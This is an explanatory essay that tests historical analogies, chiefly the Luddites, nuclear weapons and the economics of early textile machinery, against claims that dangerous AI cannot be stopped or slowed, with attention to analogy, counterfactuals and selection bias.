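# Technologies judged dangerous and pursued anyway: the Luddites, the nuclear arms race, and what they show about stopping AI

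## What the analogies claim and how a past case can count as evidence

Several technologies came into wide use even though people who knew them well had called them dangerous. Some of the objectors stood to lose from the technology. Between 1811 and 1816 the Luddites, textile workers in the English Midlands and North, broke machines that threatened their trades, but mill owners went on installing machines. Other objectors helped build what they had warned about. The physicist Leó Szilárd pressed his colleagues to keep their research on nuclear fission secret, and later worked on the American project that produced the atomic bomb. Why such warnings failed, and whether they ever succeed, has become a practical question, because people who argue over whether anyone can stop or slow artificial intelligence (AI) often settle the matter by pointing to the Luddites or the bomb.

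### Four claims

People cite these episodes to support at least four different claims, and a case that is relevant to one may not help assess another.

The *inevitability claim* is that somebody will develop a useful or powerful technology no matter how dangerous it is or who objects. Kim makes a version of this claim in *What the Luddites tell us about the US midterms*, which argues that firms will use every means to become more efficient, so they will inevitably adopt any technology that greatly raises productivity.

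The *rival claim* is that a competitor forces one to build. PJ Media's *Free AI* (2026), an American opinion column, quotes the writer Adam Thierer warning that if American companies slow down, "the Chinese are there waiting". The rival claim is weaker than the inevitability claim because it leaves open the possibility that both sides would stop if each could be sure the other would too.

The *error claim* is that people who object to a technology are mistaken about progress, exaggerating the hazards and overlooking the benefits. The same column likens opponents of AI to opponents of fossil fuels and mentions an old forecast that automation would bring 15 per cent unemployment. The everyday insult "Luddite" also implies the error claim. *Get with the times* (Bowman, 2026) defines "Luddite" as a word for technophobes and "digital dinosaurs".

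The *fairness claim* is that the objectors have a just complaint about who gains and who loses. *Kone, valta ja vastarinta*, an article in the Finnish newspaper *Kansan Uutiset*, reports the journalist Brian Merchant's argument that the Luddites understood the machines and opposed how the owners used them.

Some of these claims are compatible. Kim holds both that adoption is inevitable and that its gains are going to too few people. Likewise, a weaver who wrongly believed that machinery would impoverish England could still have been right that it would impoverish him. None of the four claims, even if true, settles whether anyone ought to build the technology, though people often use the forecast that "it will happen anyway" as an excuse.

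### What kind of danger, and what kind of stopping

Textile machines threatened livelihoods, while nuclear weapons threaten lives, including those of their owners. When one group loses its livelihood, another usually gains, so the dispute is partly about compensation. A weapon that could kill both its builders and those who object to it may leave nobody to pay compensation. People survive mass unemployment and can record that a forecast of it was right, but nobody would survive human extinction to do the same, so every extinction forecast on record is one that has not come true so far. A long list of failed job forecasts is therefore some evidence for the error claim about jobs, but almost none about AI as a danger to life. The PJ Media column discusses both fears, but its historical examples address only the fear about jobs.

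"Stopping" a technology can also mean several things. People may try to prevent its invention, like the physicists who wanted to keep fission research out of the journals. They may try to stop the adoption of an existing technology. They may want only to slow invention or adoption, like the protesters who called for a pause outside OpenAI's headquarters in March 2026. Or they may accept the technology and try to change the terms of its use. Letters signed "General Ludd", which Nottingham employers received in December 1811, asked for decent wages, regulation, qualifications for machine operators and standards for the cloth, according to Kansan Uutiset. Kim describes something similar in the American midterm elections of 2026, when voters in more than 40 cities and counties backed tighter rules on data centres. A movement can fail completely at one of these aims and do fairly well at another,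 so the claim that the Luddites failed is unclear unless it specifies the aim.

*Technological restraint* is a decision to delay, limit or give up a technology that an actor could develop and has some reason to want. Declining a technology that is useless or impossible does not count. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas uses the term more narrowly, to mean withholding a technology indefinitely, and calls the milder course "delay". He also distinguishes restraint in developing a technology from restraint in deploying it, since a state can hold back from deploying a weapon it has already designed.

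### Analogy

A *historical analogy* is an argument that what happened in a past case will, or could, happen in a present one because the two are alike in the respects that matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form: a source case resembles a target case in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target has that feature too, or one like it. The conclusion does not follow with certainty, however many resemblances there are.

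Suppose a river town bans motor ferries because their wash erodes the banks, and the boatmen run them anyway. A second town now wants to ban heavy lorries at night, and an opponent predicts that this ban will fail as the ferry ban did. The ferry ban supports that prediction only if whatever made it fail would also affect the lorry ban. Other similarities between the towns, such as both being on rivers, are irrelevant. If the boatmen earned far more from a motor ferry than they paid in fines, and hauliers would too, the opponent has a point. But if the boatmen got away with it because they could land anywhere along ten miles of unwatched bank, while every lorry must cross one bridge with a gate, the ferry case is, if anything, a reason to expect the lorry ban to hold.

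The philosopher Mary Hesse required that the feature an analogy carries over be causally connected with the resemblances between the two cases, and that no essential part of the cause be known to be missing from the new case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the causal requirement slightly too strict, because a strong statistical regularity is sometimes enough, but agrees that counting resemblances is hopeless. Nobody has found an acceptable general rule for analogical inference, so judging which resemblances are relevant takes knowledge of the particular cases.

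In *Software engineers don't get to be Luddites about AI*, Goedecke (2026) accepts the comparison between AI and the textile machines. But he argues that fellow programmers who see themselves as the weavers are really the mechanics who built the looms, since they have always made their living by automating other people's work.

An analogy can also be used only to show that an idea deserves to be taken seriously, which requires a less close match than prediction does. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that much of their value did not depend on a close match. The works used the nuclear case as a source of vocabulary for strategic rivalry, as a warning about schemes that had failed, and as a justification for discussing proposals that would otherwise sound extravagant. These uses are not evidence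 that AI will follow the same course.

### Counterfactuals

To explain why the ferry ban failed, we have to say what would have happened otherwise, for example that the ban would have held if the town had employed more constables. A claim about what would have happened if one thing had been different is a *counterfactual*. The inevitability claim is a very broad counterfactual, that the technology would have arrived whatever the objectors had done. The rival claim contains another, that the competitor would have built the technology if we had not.

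Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, explains why counterfactuals are so hard to avoid. Statisticians count degrees of freedom as the number of cases, minus the number of explanatory factors, minus one. One case and one suspected cause give 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, and nobody can legitimately infer a cause when the result is negative. The analyst therefore needs more cases, and Fearon sees only two ways to add them where experiments are impossible. The analyst can imagine the same case without the suspected cause or look for real cases in which that cause was absent.

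Comparisons with imagined cases and with real ones are both risky. An imagined case is constructed to match the real one in every respect except the one being tested, but nobody can know how it would have ended. With real cases the endings are known, but the other towns may differ in ways nobody has recorded. If the towns with many constables also had poor boatmen, a researcher will credit the constables with what the boatmen's poverty caused.

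Evidence can inform the imagined case, however. The boatmen's account books might show how large a fine would have made them give up. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?*, gives a real example from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy believed that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had sent missiles to Cuba because he doubted Kennedy's resolve, and would not have sent them if Kennedy had been firmer earlier. Evidence that emerged in the Gorbachev years suggested instead that Khrushchev sent the missiles in secret because he overestimated Kennedy's resolve and feared an invasion of the island.

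Lebow also describes an experiment in which he and the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked foreign-policy experts when a peaceful end to the missile crisis became inevitable, and when every more violent ending became impossible. These are logically the same question, but the experts saw substantially more room for chance when asked about the violent endings. How inevitable an outcome looks therefore depends partly on whether people have considered the alternatives, which is a reason to doubt the inevitability claim even if it seems obvious.

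### Selection on the outcome

Suppose a historian studies ten towns whose ferry bans failed, finds a rich merchants' guild in every one, and concludes that rich guilds defeat bans. She chose the towns because their bans failed, which is called *selection on the outcome*, so she can't tell whether the towns whose bans held had rich guilds too. Geddes (1990) points out in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* that such a study collects only half the information it needs.

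Geddes shows the damage with a theory then popular among students of economic development. Scholars had seen that the governments of five fast-growing economies (Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico) all controlled organised labour, and inferred that this control helps growth. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on the repression of labour and compared the scores with growth per head from 1960 to 1982. Among East Asian countries alone, differences in repression statistically accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in growth. In the wider sample, which included slow growers as well as fast ones, the figure was 7 per cent, and more repression went with slightly slower growth. The evidence that had persuaded people of the theory therefore did not support it, though Geddes did not claim to have refuted the theory, which might still hold once other causes were taken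 into account.

People can make the same mistake when they argue about dangerous technology. We can sort every technology by whether informed people judged it dangerous and whether anyone pursued it, and let the letters stand for the number of technologies in each cell.

| | Pursued | Not pursued |
|---|---|---|
| **Judged dangerous** | a | b |
| **Not judged dangerous** | c | d |

To estimate the chance that a warning fails, we need to count both the technologies that people pursued despite warnings and those that warnings stopped. A list of the first kind gives only half of this information. Suppose it has 20 entries. If warnings stopped 5 other technologies, they failed in 20 cases out of 25, or 80 per cent. If they stopped 180 others, they failed in 20 out of 200, or 10 per cent. The list would be the same in both cases, and a longer list would have the same problem.

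We can't tell whether warnings make any difference without the bottom row, which counts the technologies nobody warned about. With 20 cases in each of the top cells, half of all warnings fail. But if people went ahead with 90 of every 100 technologies in the bottom row, then they pursued technologies much less often when there was a warning, and the warnings may have had a large effect. Sekhon, in *Quality Meets Quantity*, urges this kind of comparison between conditional probabilities for case-study researchers, whose traditional methods test only for relationships without exceptions. Even a full table would not prove causation, because the most powerful technologies probably attract both the most warnings and the most money, and the money could hide the warnings' effect.

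Taken literally, "dangerous technology cannot be stopped" allows no exceptions, so one clear entry in cell b refutes it. Its defenders can reply that the abandoned technology was never really useful, and sometimes that will be true. But if their only ground for saying so is that nobody built it, no case could ever contradict the claim. Maas notes that people naturally reason this way, and adds that cell b is hard to fill because people remember weapons that states built and used, while proposals that came to nothing end up in footnotes. Published lists of abandoned technologies are meant to fill this gap, but taken alone they are also selected on the outcome, since they include only technologies that were abandoned.

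Drawing the table also requires deciding whose judgement of danger counts, and whether nuclear weapons make one entry or one for every country that considered building them. These decisions can change the answer. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, traces some of the disputes in that field to disagreement over how to define the outcome and which cases to compare. Anyone who quotes a rate of success or failure for warnings should explain both choices.

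### Dates and kinds of evidence

The Luddite dates below follow Kim and an Arabic-language news report, Khaberni's *قبل الذكاء الاصطناعي.. عمال حطموا الآلات خوفاً على وظائفهم*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1811 | Machine-breaking, the deliberate destruction of machinery by workers as protest or pressure on employers, begins around Nottingham |
| 1812 | Parliament makes machine-breaking punishable by death |
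| January 1813 | The authorities hang 17 men at York |
| 1816 | The Luddite movement dies away |
| 1938 | Scientists discover nuclear fission |
| 1945 | The United States tests the first atomic bomb and drops two on Japan |
| 1946 | The United States presents the Baruch Plan, a scheme for international control of atomic energy, to the United Nations |
| 1957–1961 | Many Americans believe in a "missile gap", a large Soviet lead in long-range missiles |
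| 1968 | The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opens for signature |
| 2000 | The computer scientist Bill Joy calls for "relinquishment" of technologies that are too dangerous, AI possibly among them |
| September 2026 | The head of the AI company Anthropic warns that AI is advancing faster than people's ability to control it, and asks for a slower pace |

No single kind of source can test all four claims. Historians can learn from archives what the people involved wanted, feared and believed at the time, and so which counterfactuals are reasonable. Economic data help test the error and fairness claims by showing who lost wages or work to a machine and for how long. Declassified intelligence, compared with what governments told the public, is the best test of whether a rival was as close as people said. Treaty records and warhead counts show whether states changed what they built after an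 agreement. Mathematical models cannot establish what anyone did, but they can show which assumptions the rival claim needs. Only collections of cases can fill the empty cells of the table. Experiments and surveys can measure how far an analogy, or talk of a race, sways people, but not whether it is sound. Judging whether any of this applies to AI then requires directly comparing the causes in each case, as with the lorry ban.

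## What the archives show about the Luddites

Magistrates, army officers, employers and prosecutors wrote most of the surviving documents about the Luddites. The Luddites' own writings are mainly anonymous letters, proclamations and songs. Binfield's *Luddites and Luddism* puts a selection of them online, and his printed collection holds nearly 200 more. The British Society for Literature and Science's review of the collection, *Binfield, Kevin (ed), Writings of the Luddites* (2017), notes that he does not expect the texts to explain the whole movement. The Luddites swore each other to secrecy and kept no minutes, and their neighbours seldom talked. We therefore know a good deal about which machines the Luddites broke and how the government responded, but less about what they wanted, which historians have to infer partly from their choice of targets.

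### The trades and their machines

In the Midlands the Luddites broke stocking frames. William Lee, a Nottinghamshire clergyman, had invented the frame in 1589, and generations of knitters had earned their living on it. Most worked at home on frames rented from hosiers, the merchants who sold the stockings. The knitters of 1811 objected to a particular way of using the frame. A skilled knitter shaped each stocking on the machine, which gave it finished edges, but a worker on a wide frame could knit a broad sheet of fabric for others to cut and sew into stockings. These "cut-ups" were cheap and tended to come apart at the seams, and the knitters blamed them for lowering prices and ruining the trade's reputation. Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking*, a textbook account, adds that Luddites wanted minimum wages and a ban on flooding the trade with workers who had served no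 apprenticeship. It quotes a Luddite song in praise of "full fashioned work at the old fashioned price".

According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the poet Lord Byron told the House of Lords in February 1812 that one kind of frame let one man do the work of many. He said people in the trade called its poor output "Spider work". Hobsbawm (1952) argues in *The machine breakers* that the Midland attacks of 1811–12 were not aimed at new machinery. Hobsbawm is probably nearer the truth, because Byron had spent only a short time in Nottinghamshire and was arguing for a cause. But the historian Randall confirms that the knitters singled out wide frames.

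In the West Riding of Yorkshire, two machines threatened to eliminate the croppers' trade. Croppers finished woollen cloth by raising the nap (the loose fibres on its surface) and cutting it level with enormous hand shears. A gig mill raised the nap mechanically, and a shearing frame cut it. A history of the movement published by Murray State University describes the croppers as by far the most numerous and active of the Yorkshire Luddites. They were well organised, and Hobsbawm thinks they fought longer and harder than other trades because they still had so much control over who could be hired.

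In Lancashire and Cheshire, the Luddites attacked steam-powered looms, which threatened cotton weavers who worked by hand. Power looms were still rare in 1812, so the weavers were mostly resisting a loss that had not yet happened. History of Information's *The Ludd Machine-Breaking Riots Occur* reprints an old account of rioters at Stockport who set fire to a Mr Goodwin's house in April and destroyed his steam looms. Protest in the North West also overlapped with efforts to build trade unions and reform Parliament.

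The Luddites can seem to have had nothing against machines if one studies only Nottingham, or to have opposed them if one studies only the croppers.

### Petitions and letters

For most of the eighteenth century, some laws favored textile workers. A statute of 1563 allowed justices of the peace to set wages each year, and other old laws regulated apprenticeship and the making of cloth. Appeals to the government sometimes worked. When weavers rioted in the West Country in 1726–7, Hobsbawm writes, ministers suggested that the two sides meet and frame a proper petition. Parliament then approved a collective agreement that gave the weavers most of what they wanted in return for a perfunctory apology.

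Parliament was dismantling these protections by the time of the Luddites, a process Horn (2005) traces in *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution*. The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 banned trade unions. In 1809 Parliament abolished the remaining laws protecting the woollen trade, and by 1814 it had also ended the old apprenticeship rules and the justices' power over wages.

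Workers kept petitioning. In 1812, with soldiers already in Nottinghamshire, the framework knitters promoted a bill to regulate their trade. The Commons passed a weakened version, but the Lords rejected it. Navickas, in *Luddism, Incendiarism, and the Defence of Rural 'Task-scapes' in 1812*, points out that workers generally used machine-breaking alongside strikes and negotiation. It is therefore too simple to say that the Luddites began breaking machines only after every lawful method had failed.

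They also sent threatening letters, many signed with some version of the name Ned Ludd. In the story Randall tells, Ned was an apprentice knitter whose work was too loose. When told to "square his needles", a trade term for adjusting the frame, he took the phrase literally and flattened the mechanism with a hammer. Randall finds him a surprising figurehead because he was hardly heroic. One letter signed "E. Lud" demanded more bread and threatened blood, but Midland letter-writers often made legal arguments. They cited the charter of the Company of Framework Knitters, which they read as giving the trade the right to police its own standards, and argued that hosiers selling cut-ups were breaking the law.

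### The attacks and the troops

Horn counts at least 100 separate attacks in the first Midland outbreak, which began in 1811 and died down in February 1812. The attackers destroyed about 1,000 frames, worth between £6,000 and £10,000, or 4 per cent of the roughly 25,000 in the region. Scattered outbreaks up to early 1817 destroyed a few hundred more. Horn puts the damage from the first outbreaks in all regions at perhaps £100,000, so most of it was in the North, where the targets included whole factories.

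The Luddites generally left alone machines they did not regard as a threat. Rioters in Lancashire had made a similar distinction in 1778–80, when they spared spinning jennies with 24 spindles or fewer, which fitted in a cottage, and destroyed the larger ones suited only to factories.

The authorities had great difficulty catching Luddites. The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?* reproduces a poster offering a £200 reward after masked men with pistols and hammers broke five frames in the house of George Ball, a knitter at Lenton. At Horn's valuation, the reward was at least four times what the frames were worth. Hobsbawm says nobody in Nottinghamshire denounced a Luddite, although many small masters must have known who had broken their frames.

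The northern attacks were larger and bloodier. On 9 April 1812 up to 300 men burned Joseph Foster's woollen mill at Horbury after he refused the magistrates' advice to take down his machinery. Two nights later a crowd attacked William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds. EBSCO puts their number at 100 and The Victorian Web at about 150. Cartwright was waiting with armed workmen and a few soldiers, who shot two attackers dead. Later that month defenders at Daniel Burton's steam-loom factory in Middleton, Lancashire, killed five people and wounded eighteen, but a crowd of colliers came back and completed the attack. On 28 April Luddites shot dead a mill owner, William Horsfall, on the road over Crosland Moor.

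Fear spread well beyond the places attacked. Navickas draws on the diary of Matthew Tomlinson, a farmer near Wakefield, who heard that the Luddites would come for threshing machines next. Many of his neighbours dismantled theirs. Tomlinson thought this unwise, because labourers who had never meant to break a machine would get the idea from seeing their employers panic. He kept his own running, but stood guard over his grain stacks with a loaded gun until nearly one in the morning. On 10 May somebody burned a threshing machine at Soothill, about six miles away. A count of broken machines would understate what the Luddites achieved, because it would leave out the machines that farmers dismantled out of fear.

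The government deployed 12,000 troops against the Luddites in 1812. This was an extraordinary number of soldiers to use as police, but Wellington commanded about 50,000 British, Portuguese and other allied troops at the battle of Salamanca that July. The common claim that more soldiers were sent against the Luddites than against Napoleon is therefore false for 1812. It comes from Hobsbawm's remark that the 12,000 greatly outnumbered the army Wellington took to the Iberian Peninsula in 1808, which Horn puts at fewer than 10,000 men. That army was a first landing, and reinforcements soon enlarged it. Many of the men sent against the Luddites were also militia or part-time cavalry.

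### The death penalty and the York trials

An act of 1788 had made breaking stocking frames punishable by transportation, or exile to a penal colony. The government's new bill made it punishable by death and required people to report any frames broken in their houses. The Victorian Web states that machine-breaking had been a capital offence since 1721, but Byron told the Lords that the existing punishment was transportation, and the Earl of Liverpool, who presented the bill there, acknowledged that parts of it were new.

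Liverpool defended the death penalty as a deterrent. He conceded that the main difficulty was detection, but argued that terror might work where milder penalties had failed, and that the law was only temporary. Byron, in his first speech to the House, answered that the men were starving and that death would not frighten people who already saw it as a relief. He added that witnesses who had refused to inform when the penalty was transportation would be even less willing when it was death. Lord Holland agreed, and said he had been told on the best authority that the prospect of the law was already making detection harder. He preferred to offer rewards for information without forcing informers to testify, and to make householders pay for frames broken under their roofs unless they had tried to protect them.

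Parliament passed the bill, but the record of frame-breaking gives Liverpool little support. The first wave in the Midlands had died down by the time the Lords debated the bill on 27 February, and several more waves came after it became law. In December 1813 Parliament replaced death with transportation for life, and in 1817, after further attacks, it restored the death penalty. The threat of death may still have prevented some attacks, but its effect is hard to separate from the effects of soldiers and wage concessions.

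The act covered only hosiery and lace machines, not the shearing frames of Yorkshire, so prosecutors there relied on other laws. The *Report of proceedings under Commissions of Oyer & Terminer and Gaol Delivery* covers the trials of 64 people before a special court at York between 2 and 12 January 1813. The authorities hanged three men on 8 January for Horsfall's murder and fourteen more on 16 January, five of them for the attack on Rawfolds and most of the others for robberies. A broadside sold at the time, *Execution of the Luddites, at York*, lists the crimes as rioting, house breaking, robbery and murder. Luddite Bicentenary's *12th January 1813* (2013), which reproduces the judge's sentencing speech, shows that the court also convicted men of administering unlawful oaths.

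Horn puts the total hanged in 1812 and 1813 at more than thirty, and dozens of others were sent to Australia. But the history published by Murray State University attributes the movement's decline in Lancashire and Cheshire to acquittals and pardons rather than the hangings. A court at Lancaster cleared dozens of the accused, and the government offered to pardon men who took an oath of loyalty.

### What the historians dispute

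Hobsbawm's essay separates two kinds of wrecking. Sometimes workers wanted to be rid of a machine. More often they did not object to the machine itself and broke it because it was valuable to the employer, just as they might burn his hayricks. Hobsbawm called this second practice "collective bargaining by riot" and counted the Midland Luddites as an example. He was arguing against a tradition that saw the Luddites as blind and desperate, resisting machines that were bound to be adopted anyway.

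Hobsbawm's best evidence is an 1814 letter from the town clerk of Nottingham. The knitters were then on strike against a firm whose men mostly owned their frames, so they could hurt it by refusing to work. But most firms rented frames out and used them to control their workmen. The clerk thought breaking the frames was perhaps the most effective weapon against those firms. Hobsbawm adds that frame-breaking also kept a strike together. Knitters were poor, lived scattered among villages and had no strike fund, so there was always a danger that some would go back to work, which they couldn't do if their frames were broken.

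E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), saw Luddism as the moment of crisis when the state repealed the old protective laws and imposed a free market "upon and against the will and conscience of the working people" (quoted in Navickas). He also believed that England could have had a revolution in these years. Horn reports that most historians now reject this claim because the country was too well governed and too heavily policed.

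Navickas objects to fitting the events into any single story, such as one about class or the rise of trade unions. In her account, Luddism grew out of local quarrels and older habits of protest, many of them rural, and much of its force came from the imagination of frightened property owners. Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, notes that the major waves of machine-breaking coincided with economic crises, which fits the view that hunger drove them. Wheat reached 126 shillings a quarter in May 1812, twice its average in the 1790s. Economic historians such as David Landes and Joel Mokyr, whom Horn criticises, have treated the resistance as a minor obstacle with little chance of success.

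Several of these readings can be true together. Hunger can explain why knitters acted in 1811, and their weak position as scattered workers who rented their tools can explain why they chose to break machines. Hobsbawm's theory fits the Midlands best. It is less convincing for the croppers, because no wage bargain could have saved men whose whole skill a machine was about to replace. Hobsbawm partly recognises this by treating them as an exception. In *We Can Do Better than Luddism*, the historian Snow (2026) adds a caution about motives in general. Employers often brought in machines to weaken their workers, so the workers encountered the technology and its effects together, and few recorded what they would have accepted under other conditions.

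### What the machine-breakers won

The Midland Luddites won some concessions, as we would expect if they were bargaining. Horn records that Nottingham hosiers raised wages and stopped making cut-ups, and that shearing frames went out of use for a time in Yorkshire in 1812. He considers all these gains short-lived.

Some machine-breakers before and after the Luddites did better. Shearmen in Wiltshire burned mills and ricks in a campaign that ended in 1802, and the gig mill did not return there until after 1815. An attack at Leicester in 1787 seems to have kept out mechanised spinning for a generation. Farm labourers, who broke threshing machines in the Swing riots of 1830, may have had the most lasting success. Hobsbawm warns that we can't tell how much of this to credit to the workers, because many employers disliked the machines too. Merchants and manufacturers in Rossendale, Lancashire,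 had passed resolutions against power looms some years before workers smashed them.

Since so many employers, as well as workers, distrusted the machines, it is not obvious why the machines spread, and the answer bears on the inevitability claim. Hobsbawm gives two reasons. The first is that a new machine often made no clear profit at first, and most owners bought one defensively, fearing bankruptcy if a competitor got ahead. The second is that the state used law and soldiers to support the few who went first. The first reason is a commercial form of the rival claim, and Wiltshire's experience supports it. Horn finds a fairly clear success against machines only in the West Country, which was already losing its woollen trade to Yorkshire. The second reason was a political choice, and Parliament had chosen differently in the 1720s.

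### France

To see how much the state's choice mattered, Horn compares Britain with France, where employers could not count on such protection. Workers there wrecked machines on a large scale in 1789, while the old regime was collapsing. On 14 July, as a crowd in Paris stormed the Bastille, several hundred people broke into workshops in a suburb of Rouen and destroyed English-style textile machines. By the end of the unrest that autumn, rioters in the area had wrecked more than 700 spinning jennies.

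At Troyes, in Champagne, a crowd murdered the mayor, Claude Huez, on 9 September. Placards had accused him of favouring machines and had also complained about food. The next day the city's rulers banned mechanised spinning, although they knew this would put at least 800 people out of work. Local firms quietly dropped their plans to buy new machinery and moved into linen and fine hand-woven cotton. When some of them tried to bring in jennies in 1791, hundreds of women spinners gathered and stopped them. Substantial investment did not resume until Napoleon took power at the end of the decade.

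Two inventors illustrate Horn's contrast between England and France. A mob destroyed James Hargreaves's first spinning jenny in Lancashire in 1767, and he moved to Nottinghamshire, a county notorious for attacks on machinery, and carried on. Jacques Sauvade set up a water-powered metal workshop at Saint-Étienne, and fork-makers burned it down in September 1789. He spent two years seeking compensation, received less than a third of the 5,000 livres he had invested, and eventually moved his fork-making to the Vosges, hundreds of kilometres away. Horn concludes that English employers could risk provoking their workers because they did not expect a revolution, whereas French employers had just lived through one. He argues that this had helped to put England about a generation ahead by 1815.

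Other historians disagree. Charles Ballot, who studied the arrival of machinery in France, concluded that workers' hostility was not a serious obstacle, and Frank Manuel and more recent writers have agreed. Horn himself lists other things that held French industry back after 1800, including war and shortages of raw materials and skilled labour. Comparing only two countries also cannot isolate one cause.

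His evidence from Troyes is better because it shows the decision being made. The ban came one day after the murder. The manufacturers also wrote in 1791 that they had stopped buying machines because rioters attacked them, but they were asking the National Assembly for money at the time and had reason to blame the crowd. Popular violence probably delayed mechanisation in several French towns for about a decade. It could do so only because public authority had nearly collapsed, and at Troyes it put other workers out of work.

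### The shipwrights

Snow thinks the Luddites chose badly and shipwrights did better. Eighteenth-century shipwrights in the royal dockyards went on strike to defend their control of the working day and their right to take home waste timber. Between the 1790s and the 1800s the naval administrator Samuel Bentham reorganised the yards, partly with machinery, and the old way of working disappeared. John Gast, a shipwright whom the Portsmouth yard had dismissed in 1797, went to work in private yards on the Thames. There he built mutual aid societies into an early union and defended it before Parliament. He also helped found institutes where working people could study science, and he left the machines alone. Snow links his movement to the parliamentary reform of 1832 and, much later, to national healthcare, and presents Gast as a model for workers facing AI.

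Gast's career shows that English workers in this period could organise without breaking machines, but a shipwright had advantages that a stocking knitter lacked. Hobsbawm observes that workers were always on the defensive, whatever tactics they used, unless they were few in number and had scarce skills. Ships still needed shipwrights after Bentham's reforms, while a cloth mill with shearing frames needed very few croppers. The later triumphs that Snow describes also had many other causes, and they came too late for anyone who had lost a trade in 1812.

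### Arguments for machinery, and an insult

While soldiers were being sent against the Luddites, politicians also argued that machinery was good for workers. In the Lords debate of 1812, the Lord Chancellor said that the Nottingham rioters were mistaken about their own interests, because improvements in machinery worked to their advantage. The Earl of Lauderdale blamed government policy for much of the distress, but agreed that every improvement soon created more demand for labour than there had been before. These are early and confident versions of the claim that the Luddites were mistaken. According to Hansard, neither man offered figures, and economic data are needed to check whether workers' wages bore them out.

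Some radicals made the same case. William Cobbett, the best-known radical journalist of the day, published "A Letter to the Luddites" in 1816, arguing that nobody could have a solid objection to machinery, because an employer who saved on wages in one place would spend the money on wages somewhere else. Griffin shows that by 1831 Cobbett had come to think threshing machines were unprofitable for farmers, and asked why iron-founders and horses should do work that hungry labourers in the parish could do. The economist David Ricardo also became less optimistic about machinery. In 1821 he added a chapter to his *Principles of Political Economy* accepting that it could harm workers as a class.

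Campaigners aimed a more organised effort at workers after the riots of 1830. The publisher Charles Knight addressed *The Results of Machinery* (1831), a cheap book, to "the Working-Men of the United Kingdom" and promised cheap production and increased employment in its subtitle. The Society for the Diffusion of Useful Knowledge, a body of reformers who wanted to educate the public, sponsored it. The book was *propaganda* in the neutral sense of organised persuasion of the public by a state or interest, whether true, exaggerated or false. Andrew Ure's *The Philosophy of Manufactures* (1835) likewise described factory machines as relieving workers of heavy toil. But Ure also praised an automatic spinning machine because it helped masters subdue unruly skilled spinners, a use close to what the machine-breakers had suspected.

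The machine-breakers first called themselves Luddites. Officials then applied the name to all the disturbances, although, as Hobsbawm notes, these included several mostly unrelated kinds of machine-breaking. The movement's defeat shaped the word's later meaning more than its demands did. The quick suppression of the Luddites encouraged a belief that machine-breaking never succeeded, and Victorian admirers of the early manufacturers exaggerated the riots to make their heroes look braver. In 1956 a Labour spokesman assured Parliament that organised workers were not wedded to a "Luddite Philosophy". Griffin describes the modern insult as steeped in scorn. It fits the knitters of Nottingham badly, since they worked a complicated machine every day and mainly wanted hosiers to stop using it to make bad stockings.

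## Economic data on machines, wages and riots

Economic historians have collected figures on wages, employment and numbers of machines, which the politicians of 1812 did not offer. We can use these figures to ask whether the workers were right to expect harm, and whether breaking machines slowed their spread.

### Spinners and weavers

*Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) follows the wages of cotton workers. Its evidence applies directly to the Lancashire weavers who attacked steam looms in 1812, but only indirectly to the stocking knitters and croppers.

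To make cotton cloth, spinners turn raw cotton into yarn and weavers turn the yarn into fabric. Machines transformed spinning first. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work. Samuel Crompton's spinning machine, the mule, cut this to 2,000 hours around 1780, and power-assisted mules cut it to 300 by about 1795. People who had spun at home lost that income, but the cheap yarn created more work for weavers, who still worked by hand. Weaving was easy to learn, needed little equipment and could be done at home, so many former spinners took it up. By one account, a weaver in the good years between 1780 and 1800 earned 40 shillings for four days' work.

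Cotton workers rioted against spinning machines in 1779 and then stopped resisting them. The historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, attributed this to the growth of weaving, which soon gave work to anyone the spinning machines had displaced.

The power loom then mechanised weaving too, and this time the weavers had no neighbouring hand trade to move into. The figures below come mostly from the statistician George Wood, who published them in 1910. There were 240 old pence in a pound.

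| Year | Handloom weavers | Factory weavers | Power looms | Handloom weaver's weekly wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | few | – | 240 pence |
| 1813 | 212,000 | 3,000 | 2,400 | – |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 11,000 | 14,150 | 99 pence |
| 1833 | 213,000 | 75,000 | at least 100,000 | 75 pence (in 1830) |

Factory workers earned about 120 pence a week in both 1806 and 1820. Handloom weavers earned twice that in 1806, but a fifth less than factory workers by 1820. Weavers' real wages (what their pay could buy) fell by more than half between those years on every price index Acemoglu and Johnson use. Near Colne in Lancashire, a weaving family of six could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814, 25 in 1819 and 12 in 1833.

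A parliamentary committee of 1835 measured the fall in weavers' pay by the food it could buy. Around 1800 a weaver's weekly income would buy 100 pounds of flour, 142 of oatmeal, 826 of potatoes or 55 of meat, an average of 281 pounds. By 1818–25 the average was 103. Weavers were petitioning for help at the time and had a motive to exaggerate, but witnesses with no sympathy for them gave similar accounts. The weekly figures may understate the loss, because employers paid by the piece and weavers worked longer to make up for falling rates, perhaps 14 to 16 hours a day by the 1830s.

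It is less clear how much of the fall in handloom weavers' wages the power loom caused. By 1820 their wages had already fallen by 59 per cent, but there were still 17 handloom weavers for every power loom. The historian David Landes estimated that early power looms were hardly faster than handlooms, and that by the mid-1820s they were up to seven and a half times as fast. Even at the later speed, the power looms of 1820 could have replaced only about 106,000 weavers, and those of 1813 only 18,000. Piece rates for muslin at Bolton had been falling since 1800, when factories had almost no power looms.

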